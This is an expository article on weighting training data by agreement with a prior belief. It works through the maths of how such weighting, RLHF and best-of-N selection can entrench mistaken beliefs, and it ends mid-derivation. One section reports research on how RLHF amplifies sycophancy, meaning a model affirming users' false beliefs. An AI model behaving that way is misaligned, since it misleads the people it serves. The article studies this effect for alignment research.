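# Reweighting training data toward prior beliefs, and how it can entrench errors

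## What it means to weight training data by agreement with a belief

Developers seldom give every example equal influence when they train a machine learning model. They repeat some examples, play down others and throw many away. They often give an example more weight if it fits what they already believe or what an existing model predicts. This removes a lot of bad data with little effort, but when the belief or prediction is wrong, the examples that could correct it lose influence.

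The *prior belief* is the view used to score the data, held before training on them. The term "belief" here does not imply a mind. A prior belief can be a rule of thumb, a reward model (a model trained on human or AI judgements to score responses), a written specification of how a model should behave, or the predictions of the model being trained.

### Losses, weights and copies

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make one number small. For each example $i$, a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how far the model's output lies from the label, the answer that the example supplies. Standard training minimises the average of these losses, as Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out. A *weight* $w_i$ multiplies the loss of one example:

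$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of this sum, so an example with weight 3 contributes three times as much to the step as it would with weight 1, the same as including three copies of it. A weight of 0 removes the example. Filtering is weighting with only the values 0 and 1.

Developers of large language models mostly weight data by repeating documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a curve that sets how many times each web page is repeated, based on its rank on a quality classifier. In the report's illustration, the bottom 40% of pages get no copies and the top 5% get seven. An ordinary quality filter would be a step on the same plot, because it drops pages below a cutoff and keeps one copy of each page above it. The developers found that the curve worked better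 than the step when data were scarce. To draw 250 billion tokens (word fragments) from a pool of a trillion, taking several copies of the best 5% and single copies of other pages worked better than taking the top quarter once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same scheme with twenty quality tiers.

Copying examples and multiplying their losses are equivalent only on average. Most training computes each step from a small random batch, and An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, showed that the two methods then differ in how much the steps vary. If a group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, reweighting multiplies its losses by 6. Its examples still appear rarely, but each one moves the parameters a lot. Sampling the group more often produces the same average step with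 less variance. In a toy problem with these proportions, a run that started near the correct solution left it within a few steps under reweighting but stayed there under resampling. These results are a reason to sample rare kinds of examples more often rather than give them large weights.

The multiplier of 6 is an instance of *importance weighting*, an older practice with a different justification. An importance weight is the density of an input in some target population divided by its density in the training data. Kimura and Hino give the standard result that if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations, the expected weighted loss on the training data equals the expected unweighted loss on the target. The target comes from a source outside the training data, such as a census or a sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. A weight based on agreement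 can also be written as such a ratio, but its target is a population nobody has observed, in which the prior belief holds more often than it does in the data. That population may be closer to the truth than the data are if the belief is right and the data are noisy, but it is further away if the belief is wrong.

### Where the belief comes from

The simplest prior belief is a heuristic. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open language model, uses the heuristic that text which many websites copy is probably worth reading. Its developers gave a weight of 3 to documents with two to five duplicates, 5 to those with six to 100, 8 to those with 101 to 1,000, and 10 to those with more than 1,000. They chose these weights by judgement, with some help from small experiments.

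Much of alignment training relies on reward models, which are trained on *preference pairs*. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score $r$. The modeled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.

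In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the same loss on pairs but replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable a response is under the language model being trained than under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

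DPO's gradient already gives more weight to pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label. The weight approaches 1 when the model confidently ranks a pair against its label and 0 when it confidently ranks the pair with it. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight. An extra weight that favours agreement counteracts it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reward models as the prior belief when filtering a pool of 40 million preference pairs down to 26 million. One check accepted any pair whose label the current reward model gave a probability above 50%, and sent the rest to language models, which judged them with similar human-labelled pairs for reference. Another check required the label to agree with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the language-model judges or the current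 reward model.

The belief can be a specification written in prose. For example, in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which describes at length the values and conduct it wants from the model. Claude uses the constitution to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings order responses by how well they fit the constitution, according to a model's interpretation of it.

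The belief can come from the model's own predictions, without an outside judge. One method samples many answers to the same question from the model and treats the most frequent one as correct. Self-paced learning also relies on the model's predictions, since it favours examples on which the model's loss is already low.

Each of these beliefs yields an *agreement score*, a number that measures how well an example fits the belief. The score can be a count of duplicates, a difference between two rewards, a rank, or a share of the model's answers. The developer then chooses a rule that turns scores into weights.

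### Why an example may disagree

Whether a training example agrees with a belief is separate from whether it is correct. *TRUER* (2026), which trains a model to correct rewards based on majority answers, sorts candidate solutions into four groups: majority-correct, majority-wrong, minority-correct and minority-wrong. It then emphasizes wrong majorities and correct minorities in training. This sorting requires known answers, which most training data lack. Without them, a low agreement score has at least four possible explanations.

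The label may be wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list tired annotators, inattentive crowdworkers and AI judges that favour long but false answers as sources of wrong labels. Some errors are obvious, such as the negative label on "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" in a well-known set of film reviews.

A training example may be beyond the model's capacity. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) scored preference pairs by the loss they produced in models trained on the other half of the dataset, then trained models of different sizes on growing shares of the data, easiest pairs first. A model with 3 billion parameters did best on the easiest 64% of pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. The same pairs, those between the 64% and 81% marks, hurt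 the small model and helped the large one.

The example may be ambiguous, in which case there is no correct label for the model to miss. Preference labels are judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and cultural assumptions, and two reasonable annotators may disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The prior belief may also be wrong. An example whose correct label contradicts the belief is a *contrary case*. For instance, the belief may be that longer responses are better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite earlier work in which judges in open preference datasets chose the longer response 56–63% of the time. Reward models turn this mild preference into a strong correlation between length and score. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model on a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. The model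 picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when it was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time, below chance, when it was plainer. If that reward model had been used to screen training data, it would have marked more than half of those correct, plainer responses as disagreeing with the belief.

When the overseer (the people or models whose judgements supply the training signal) does not notice a tendency of this kind, the class of cases on which it errs in a consistent direction is called a *blind spot*. How such errors pass from overseers into models is a separate subject.

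The right response depends on which of the four explanations applies. Downweighting a mislabelled example improves the data. Downweighting an example that the model cannot learn, or one with no right answer, usually does little harm. Downweighting a contrary case removes evidence against the belief. If the belief is mistaken, enough of this leads to *entrenchment*, where an error persists because the training process discounts the evidence that would correct it.

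A mislabelled pair and a correctly labelled pair that contradicts the belief get the same weight if they have the same agreement score. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested how well common measures of difficulty, such as how late a network learns an example, can identify wrong labels. They gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs. The measures scored between 0.58 and 0.90 at picking these out, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the examples that the network had learned last, the classifier got worse because they had also removed correctly labelled examples.

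Adding a second test improved the result to 0.94. The test was to train the network further on fresh data and see which old examples it forgot. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare but correct ones slowly. The improvement came from information that the first round of scores did not contain.

Published estimates of label noise deserve some caution because a label that disagrees with a model's prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Pan and colleagues ran an automatic label checker, which compares labels with a model's predictions, on public preference datasets and reported the share it flagged as estimated noise: 6% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. If every flag in SHP marked a wrong label, the dataset's labels would match people's preferences barely more often than coin tosses would. But ambiguous comparisons and faults in the checking model would also produce flags.

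Reversing labels and retraining is a crude but sometimes useful way to test whether the labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that their checks had discarded, added them to the training data, and saw their best model's average benchmark score rise from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of those labels were evidently backwards. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of a small, carefully made dataset and saw no improvement, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem there.

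### The case for the practice

Bad labels make models worse, and training does not reliably average them out. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their initial reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the curated mixture, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

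Another argument for giving less weight to pairs the model disagrees with is stability. If a pair is mislabeled and the model ranks the two responses correctly, the DPO factor is large, so the pair pushes the model strongly toward the wrong ranking for as long as the model keeps the correct one. Giving such pairs less weight limits the damage. The results of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. Dropping the hardest pairs raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit came from leaving those pairs out, and the order of the rest mattered little.

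*Olmo 3* starts with 252.6 billion web documents and uses simple rules about spam, length, repetition and language to cut the pool by 84.6%. People could not review documents at that scale, so without an imperfect belief to select by, developers could in practice do very little selection.

How much the method helps depends on the belief. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of curating the same kind of data, selection by language-model judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, and annotators with detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. In each of eight early rounds, the researchers also looked for pairs on which the current reward model contradicted human-verified labels, then gathered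 more pairs like them for labelling.

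## Calculating what a weighting will amplify

Before training, a developer can calculate how a set of weights will change the make-up of the training data. The calculation requires only the weights and some property of each example, such as whether it supports a particular claim.

### The covariance identity

Let $g_i$ be the property of example $i$. It can be a number, such as length, or it can be 1 for examples with some feature and 0 for the rest. Write $\bar g$ for its plain mean over $n$ examples and $\bar w$ for the mean weight. The weighted mean is

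$$\bar g_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i g_i}{\bar w}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The numerator on the right therefore equals $\mathrm{Cov}(g,w) + \bar g\,\bar w$, and dividing by $\bar w$ gives

$$\bar g_w - \bar g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,w)}{\bar w}$$

A weighting amplifies every property that tends to come with high weight, including ones the developer never considered. If long answers agree with a belief more often than short ones, weighting by agreement also makes the average training answer longer.

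If a share $p$ of the examples have a yes-or-no property, the weighting shifts that share by $p(1-p)(\bar w_1 - \bar w_0)/\bar w$, where $\bar w_1$ and $\bar w_0$ are the mean weights of examples with and without the property, and $\bar w$ is the mean weight of all examples.

Suppose 100 cases look identical to a model, so it must give them all the same answer. The correct answer is A. Sixty cases are labeled A, and 40 are wrongly labeled B, the answer the prior belief predicts. With equal weights and the usual loss, the model gives B a probability of 40% and answers A.

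Doubling the weight of the B cases raises the mean weight to 1.4. The covariance between a case's weight and its being a B case is then $0.8 - 0.4 \times 1.4 = 0.24$. By the identity, B's share rises by $0.24/1.4$, or 17.1 percentage points, to 57.1% (80 out of 140), so the model answers B.

The answer flips when $40r$ exceeds $60$, where $r$ is the ratio of B's weight to A's, so the tipping point is a ratio of 1.5. For a 90% majority, the tipping point is 9. Removing every contrary case makes the ratio infinite, and the answer flips if even one case that agrees with the belief remains. But if the belief were right, and the 60 A labels were annotators' mistakes, doubling the weight of the B cases would correct the answer.

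Ratios above 1.5 are common. For example, K2-V2's weights for duplicated text rise from 3 to 10 with the number of copies. If the most copied pages repeated a false claim and the least copied pages corrected it, the corrections could make up 76% of the relevant pages and still receive less total weight than the pages repeating the claim.

The 100 cases are a worst case in one respect, because no visible feature distinguishes them. If a feature does separate the mislabelled cases from the rest, a flexible model can fit both groups, and the weights matter much less.

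### Weighting by reward

RLHF does not multiply losses by fixed weights, but its ideal result has the same form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version, in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt $x$, the best distribution over responses $y$ is

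$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{b\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward. The constant $b$ sets how hard training pushes toward reward, and it is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in DPO. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over the starting model's responses. Each response therefore has a weight of $e^{br}$, and $Z$ is the mean weight. The covariance identity becomes Shapira and colleagues' first theorem:

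$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{br})}{Z}$$

They use it to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false, and trace the covariance to bias in raters' preferences. Suppose the starting model affirms a user's false belief in 40% of its responses, and the reward is 1 for affirming and 0 for correcting. With $b = 0.69$, affirming responses get twice the weight of correcting ones, so the share of affirming responses rises to 57.1%, as in the 100 cases.

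When $b$ is small, $e^{br}$ is close to $1 + br$, so the shift is roughly $b\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. Comparing average rewards then gives the direction of the shift. By the second theorem, if the property's covariance with the reward is positive, any sufficiently small pressure increases the property.

Average rewards can be misleading when the pressure is strong. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, every response with the unwanted property earns a reward of 1, while a few of the others earn a very high reward and the rest earn nothing. If 1% of those others earn 10, responses with the property have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.1. At $b = 0.2$ their average weight is also higher, 1.22 against 1.06, so training amplifies the property. At $b = 0.5$ the few high-reward responses raise the average weight of the others to 2.47, against 1.65 for responses with the property, so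 training suppresses the property.

Conversely, a reward model that gives good responses higher scores on average may still amplify bad ones if a handful of them score extremely high. It is safer to compute the covariance with the weights themselves, at the weighting strength the developer intends to use.

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so the weight is $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. These weights average 1, and the third theorem is

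$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

With 16 draws, a response near the top of the ranking has a weight close to 16, one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.3, and the median response has a weight of 0.0005. These weights depend only on the ranking, so a reward model that scores agreement very slightly higher can have a large effect if the candidates are otherwise almost equally good.

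The proof assumes that no two responses tie, so the formula doesn't hold for a grader that only passes or fails responses. With such a grader, if a share $s$ of responses pass, the kept response passes with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. A pass rate of 10% becomes 81% with 16 draws.

The best-of-N formula is exact under that assumption. The exponential formula describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates, using a reward model fitted to limited data.

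Both formulas apply to one prompt at a time, but weighting a whole dataset can also change the mix of prompts. If responses about cooking agree with the belief more often than responses about medicine, weighting will increase cooking's share of the dataset.

If the starting model always gives the same answer, there are no alternative responses to upweight. In that case $p$ is 0 or 1, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero and amplification vanishes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, regardless of the user's stance, is effectively protected from this kind of amplification.

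Near-certainty protects less than that conclusion suggests, because the weight ratio can be very large. A weighting multiplies the odds of a property by the ratio between the average weights with and without it, and each further round of selection multiplies them again. After one round the shares are:

| Share before weighting | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57.1% | 87.0% | 98.5% |
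| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reweighting a model's own responses also cannot correct an error the model is certain of. If the starting model never produces the correct answer, no weighting can make that answer more common. The correction requires examples from another source.

### Counting the prior twice

Bayes' rule uses a prior belief only once, as the starting odds. For each observation, it then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

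The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so multiplying the loss by $w$ is the same as raising that probability to the power $w$. For example, a weight of one half turns a likelihood ratio of 1/4 into 1/2.

Take prior odds of 4:1 in favour of a belief. Six observations contradict it, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 each, and four support it, with a ratio of 2 each. Honest updating gives

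$$4 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 \times 2^4 = 1$$

or even odds. If the developer trusts the belief and gives the six contrary observations half weight, their combined ratio rises from 1/64 to 1/8, and the odds become $4 \times \tfrac18 \times 16 = 8$, or 8:1.

Together, the ten observations were evidence against the belief, but the weighting turned them into evidence for it. The prior set both the starting odds of 4:1 and the weight of each observation. Without the weighting, someone would need prior odds of 32:1 to end at 8:1.

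An overly strong prior would at least lose influence as data accumulated. This error grows with the data, as a sample ten times larger with the same proportions makes clear:

| Weighting | Odds after 10 observations | Odds after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight on everything | 1:1 | 1:262,144 |
| Half weight on everything | 2:1 | 1:256 |
| Half weight on contrary observations only | 8:1 | 4,096:1 |

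Giving every observation half weight is a reasonable response to noisy data. It slows learning, but enough evidence will still outweigh the prior. Giving half weight only to observations that contradict the prior is justified only if they are less informative. An audit might find, for example, that labels contradicting the prior are wrong more often than labels supporting it. The lower weight would then be based on the audit, so the prior would still be counted only once.

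People often discount surprising reports, and they are usually right to. The blog essay *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) imagines a friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote near her house, and then a polar bear. Bayes' rule, applied the same way to both reports, explains why the second is harder to believe. Its likelihood ratio may be the same, but its prior odds are much lower. It would be a mistake to dismiss the report because polar bears are unlikely, and then count it as another false report and become even surer that there are none.

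Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this double updating. In their model, some signals point to A, some to B, and some are ambiguous. People read each ambiguous signal as support for whichever answer they already think more likely, then remember only that reading.

In their worked example, two people see the same 12 signals. Three favour A, two favour B, five are ambiguous and two are empty. Each clear signal is right two thirds of the time. The first person starts with a probability of 3/4 for A and ends at 192/193. The second starts at 1/4 and ends at 1/49. If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have finished at 6/7 and 2/5, both closer to A than they began.

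The researchers also showed summaries of real studies on climate change and the death penalty to more than 600 people online. Participants at opposite extremes of prior belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they read the same summaries. On at least one of the two topics, more than half the participants ended up further from the average view than they started.

RLHF can double-count too. In the formula for $\pi_b$, the starting model's probabilities already act as a prior, and the reward adds evidence about what people like. According to *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), raters tend to prefer typical text, so even a perfect reward model can narrow what a language model writes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even among equally correct responses, raters favour those that are likelier under the starting model, and that collecting more preference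 data does not remove the effect.

If this preference adds a term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}$ to the reward, the trained model's probabilities contain a factor of $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1 + b\alpha}$. When $b\alpha$ is 0.5, starting odds of 4:1 between two equally good responses become 8:1.

A trained model that later judges other models' responses might add the same preference again. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found little sign of this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Post-training made the models' stories less surprising per token to an outside model, by 7.0–9.2% in one family and 24–25% in the other. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the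 pairs that differed most.

When the goal is to match people's preferences, counting the starting model even once may be too much, because its habits are not evidence about those preferences. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40, while the starting model favours B by 4 to 1. With $b = 1$ and a reward that fits the raters exactly, the trained model still favours B, by 4 to 1.5. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that in extreme cases the starting model's influence can push the split toward 100% for one response and 0% for the other.

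### When a wrong belief survives unlimited evidence

The weights in the odds example were fixed, but weights can also change with a belief as evidence comes in, as they do when a model's current predictions set them. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) studied the equivalent in people, which they called confirmatory bias.

In the model, a person chooses between two hypotheses and starts at even odds. Independent signals arrive one at a time, each pointing to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta > 1/2$. Once the person leans toward one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as a signal for it with probability $q$. They always read supporting signals correctly. Unaware of their misreadings, they apply Bayes' rule to the signals they think they saw.

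Suppose the person currently favours the wrong hypothesis. A signal really supports it with probability $1-\theta$, and the person misreads a contrary signal as support with probability $q\theta$. If these add up to more than one half, the person becomes more confident on average with each signal. That happens when

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

Below this threshold, the person always abandons a wrong hypothesis eventually, but above it they may never do so, however much evidence they see. The threshold is one third when signals are right 75% of the time.

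If the person misreads half of the contrary signals at that accuracy, the chance of permanent error is 7/52, or about 13%. The first signal points the wrong way with probability 0.25. From there each new signal appears to support the wrong view with probability 0.625, and the chance of never returning to even odds is 0.4. A person whose first signal was right returns to even odds with probability 1/7, which gives the error another opportunity. Writing $P$ for the overall chance of permanent error,

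$$P = 0.25 \times 0.4 + \left(0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times \tfrac17\right) P$$

and solving for $P$ gives 7/52.

Weak evidence makes permanent error more likely, raising the chance to 34% if signals are right only 60% of the time. Initially favoring the wrong hypothesis raises it further. Someone who starts by giving the wrong hypothesis a probability of 0.6, receives signals that are right 55.1% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary ones has a 79% chance of never correcting the error.

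Rabin and Schrag prove that the hypothesis a person favours in this model is, on average, more likely to be true than the alternative, although the person is too confident in it. They also describe an unusual case in which an observer who knows about the bias would favour the alternative. Signals are right 75% of the time, the person misreads 95% of contrary ones, and the person remembers four signals for their view and three against. The person puts the odds at 3:1 in favour, but the observer puts them at only 0.63:1, because the contrary signals were read correctly and many of the supporting ones may have been misread. By the same reasoning, a contrary example that survives a strict agreement filter deserves more attention than its low score suggests.

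In this simplified model, the rate of misreading doesn't depend on how confident the person is, all signals are equally strong, and nobody reinterprets old ones. Rabin and Schrag expect the main results to hold even if the rate rises with confidence.

They also considered people who overlook contrary signals instead of misreading them, which is closer to downweighting, and concluded that the results would be qualitatively the same. The threshold is different, however. A wrong belief grows stronger when supporting signals outnumber the contrary ones the person notices, that is, when $1-\theta > (1-q)\theta$. This requires $q > 2 - 1/\theta$, exactly twice the threshold for misreading. If signals are right 75% of the time, the person must overlook more than two thirds of contrary signals, compared with misreading just over one third.

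Flipping disputed labels in training data is therefore riskier than discounting them. Flipping helped Liu and colleagues because their checks were evidently right about many of the labels, but when the belief is wrong, flipping needs only half the rate that discarding does to entrench the error.

Overlooking a fraction $q$ of the contrary evidence gives that evidence an average weight of $1-q$. When signals are right 60% of the time, the wrong belief grows stronger once that weight falls below two thirds. This is the same threshold as in the 100 cases, where 60 labels were right and the ratio had to exceed 1.5.

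A fixed heuristic or a frozen reward model is in one way more dangerous than the person in Rabin and Schrag's model, because the belief it encodes never changes. If that belief is wrong and the weights pass the tipping point, more data only strengthen the error. The person, by contrast, can switch to the correct belief early on and is then biased toward the truth.

### Using a prior once

A developer can give a belief influence without using it to set the weights, for example by adding a fixed number of examples that express it. In the 100 cases, 30 extra B examples would flip the answer to B, with 70 against 60. If the dataset later grew to 600 A labels and 400 B labels, the extra examples would bring B only to 430, and the answer would return to A. Doubling the weight of B labels would keep the answer at B however large the dataset became at that ratio.

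Paul Christiano's proposal for "learning the prior" uses human beliefs deliberately and on a much larger scale. Beth Barnes describes a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using dog breeds as the example. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies that the system must later recognise stand on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", a rule that people would find absurd but that fits the labelled photographs as well as a description of the dog does.

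The proposal searches for a set of written instructions $z$ that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions $z$, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is how probable they find label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$ if they accept those instructions. People could not make enough of these judgements themselves, so models learn to imitate both kinds. People then use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns from those labels how to label the rest.

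The prior appears once in this formula, outside the sum, and every labelled photograph counts in full. Suppose people consider the dog description 1,000 times more plausible than the white-pixel rule. Photographs that fit both equally well leave the odds unchanged. If three photographs were each ten times more probable under the white-pixel rule, the odds would be even, and further evidence could overturn the human view. An agreement weight would put the belief inside the sum, where it could reduce how much those three photographs count.

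If the models imitate human judgements perfectly, the procedure matches a correct Bayesian update by someone who has seen all the data. Barnes calls the procedure more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may not fit into instructions that a person could use. One alternative replaces the text with a neural network whose parts have written explanations, but then someone must check that the explanations are true, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photographs. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later explanation of the idea, treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for alignment.

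The procedure also depends on people correctly judging how well the instructions fit each example. A consistent mistake in these judgements enters every term of the sum, so more examples do not correct it, whereas enough data can outweigh a mistaken prior, which enters only once.

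## Scoring examples and setting the weights

A developer who weights data by agreement must choose a score for each example, a rule that turns scores into weights, and a schedule for changing the weights during training. Most current practice derives from curriculum learning, in which the developer fixes the order of the examples in advance, and self-paced learning, in which the model's own losses determine which examples count.

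### Two origins

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined a curriculum as a sequence of weightings. Let $t$ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. Each example $z$ has a weight $W_t(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the developer samples examples from

$$Q_t(z) \propto W_t(z)\,P(z)$$

where $P$ is the full training distribution. No example's weight may fall as training goes on, and the variety of the data, measured by entropy, must keep growing. At the end every weight is 1, so training finishes on the unweighted data.

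Their main experiment used small images of shapes. A network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all proportions. It classified the varied shapes best when it spent the first half of the available training time on the regular ones. Mixing both sets from the start gave worse results, so having more images does not explain the gain. Training on the regular shapes alone gave poor results.

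A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to filtering. The researchers drew 50 points from two overlapping clusters and kept only those on the correct side of the ideal boundary between them. This lowered a classifier's error from 17.1% to 16.3%. The prior belief here was the best possible classifier, which nobody has for real data.

Ranking examples by hand is laborious, and what people find easy may not be easy for a model. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) therefore scores examples by how well the current model fits them. In each round, the algorithm keeps the examples that fit well, refits the model to them, and loosens the threshold, until it has included every example. When grouping noun phrases that refer to the same thing, it reached a significantly better value of the training objective than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40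 experiments, and a worse one in one. On DNA sequences for five proteins, it barely changed the test error for four but cut it from 35.4% to 30.8% for the fifth, where the standard algorithm had become stuck in a bad solution.

Curriculum learning and self-paced learning rely on different prior beliefs, so they have different weaknesses. According to *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, a fixed curriculum depends heavily on the quality of the developer's prior knowledge and ignores feedback about the learner. Self-paced learning responds to the learner but cannot use outside knowledge.

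### Choosing a score

Simple text statistics are the cheapest scores to compute. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) computed six scores, including length, readability and variety of vocabulary, for 10 billion tokens of web text. Each score took less than half an hour on one large machine and cost under two dollars, while training a small model on the same text took about 84 GPU-hours.

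Scores that are easy to compute may not measure what people mean by difficulty. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model on articles from Simple English Wikipedia and their ordinary English Wikipedia counterparts. Ordering sentences by length, word rarity or readability gave no significant improvement over random order across 15 runs. Training on the simple articles before the ordinary ones lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 69.6 to 65.3. Reversing that order raised it to 70.3.

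The statistics did not separate the two kinds of article. For example, "Today, most automotive diesels are turbocharged" has rare words but comes from the simple version, while "The history of poker is the subject of some debate" has common words but comes from the ordinary version.

Other scores come from a model. Perplexity under an existing model is a common choice, but Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't distinguish difficult text from noisy text. Models trained on documents in order of rising perplexity improved quickly and then got worse near the end, probably because the last documents were often junk. Kumar and colleagues warned against using a model's confidence as the score, because a model can be confident and wrong. They instead scored each example by how well the model predicted its given label.

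*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) scores each document by comparing the gradient of its loss with the average gradient over the whole dataset. A document scores high if a training step on it would also help with typical documents, and low if it is an outlier. The score measures agreement with a prior belief, which here is whatever most of the data have in common.

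In one test, the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half of the documents in each pass. Speech addressed to children made up 54% of the documents before filtering and more than 90% afterwards. The filter must therefore have kept over 83% of the child-directed documents and under 11% of the rest. The child-directed documents were short and held only 28% of the words, but the average gradient gave each document equal weight, regardless of length. The researchers think this biased the score against sources with few, long documents, such as books. When they gave every source the same number of equally long documents, the pattern reversed.

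A developer can find such side effects before training by applying the covariance identity to source, length and topic. A score can also help for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Schoenegger and colleagues found that many of their orderings beat random order, but sorting from high to low influence worked no more reliably than sorting from low to high. They suggest that the benefit came from putting similar documents in the same batch.

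### Hard weights and the capped loss

Self-paced learning gives each example a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights and the model's parameters together to minimise

$$E(\theta, v) = \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i v_i$$

Kumar and colleagues write $1/K$ for $\lambda$ and add a standard penalty on the parameters. The second sum rewards including examples. Without it, the algorithm could reach a total of zero by dropping all of them.

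With the parameters held fixed, example $i$ contributes $v_i(\ell_i - \lambda)$ to the objective. This term is linear in $v_i$, so the algorithm minimizes it by keeping the example (weight 1) if its loss is below $\lambda$ and dropping it (weight 0) if its loss is above $\lambda$. If the loss equals $\lambda$, any weight is equally good.

A kept example contributes $\ell_i - \lambda$ and a dropped one contributes 0. Both equal $\min(\ell_i, \lambda) - \lambda$, so with the best weights the total over $n$ examples is

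$$\min_v E(\theta, v) = \sum_i \min(\ell_i(\theta), \lambda) - n\lambda$$

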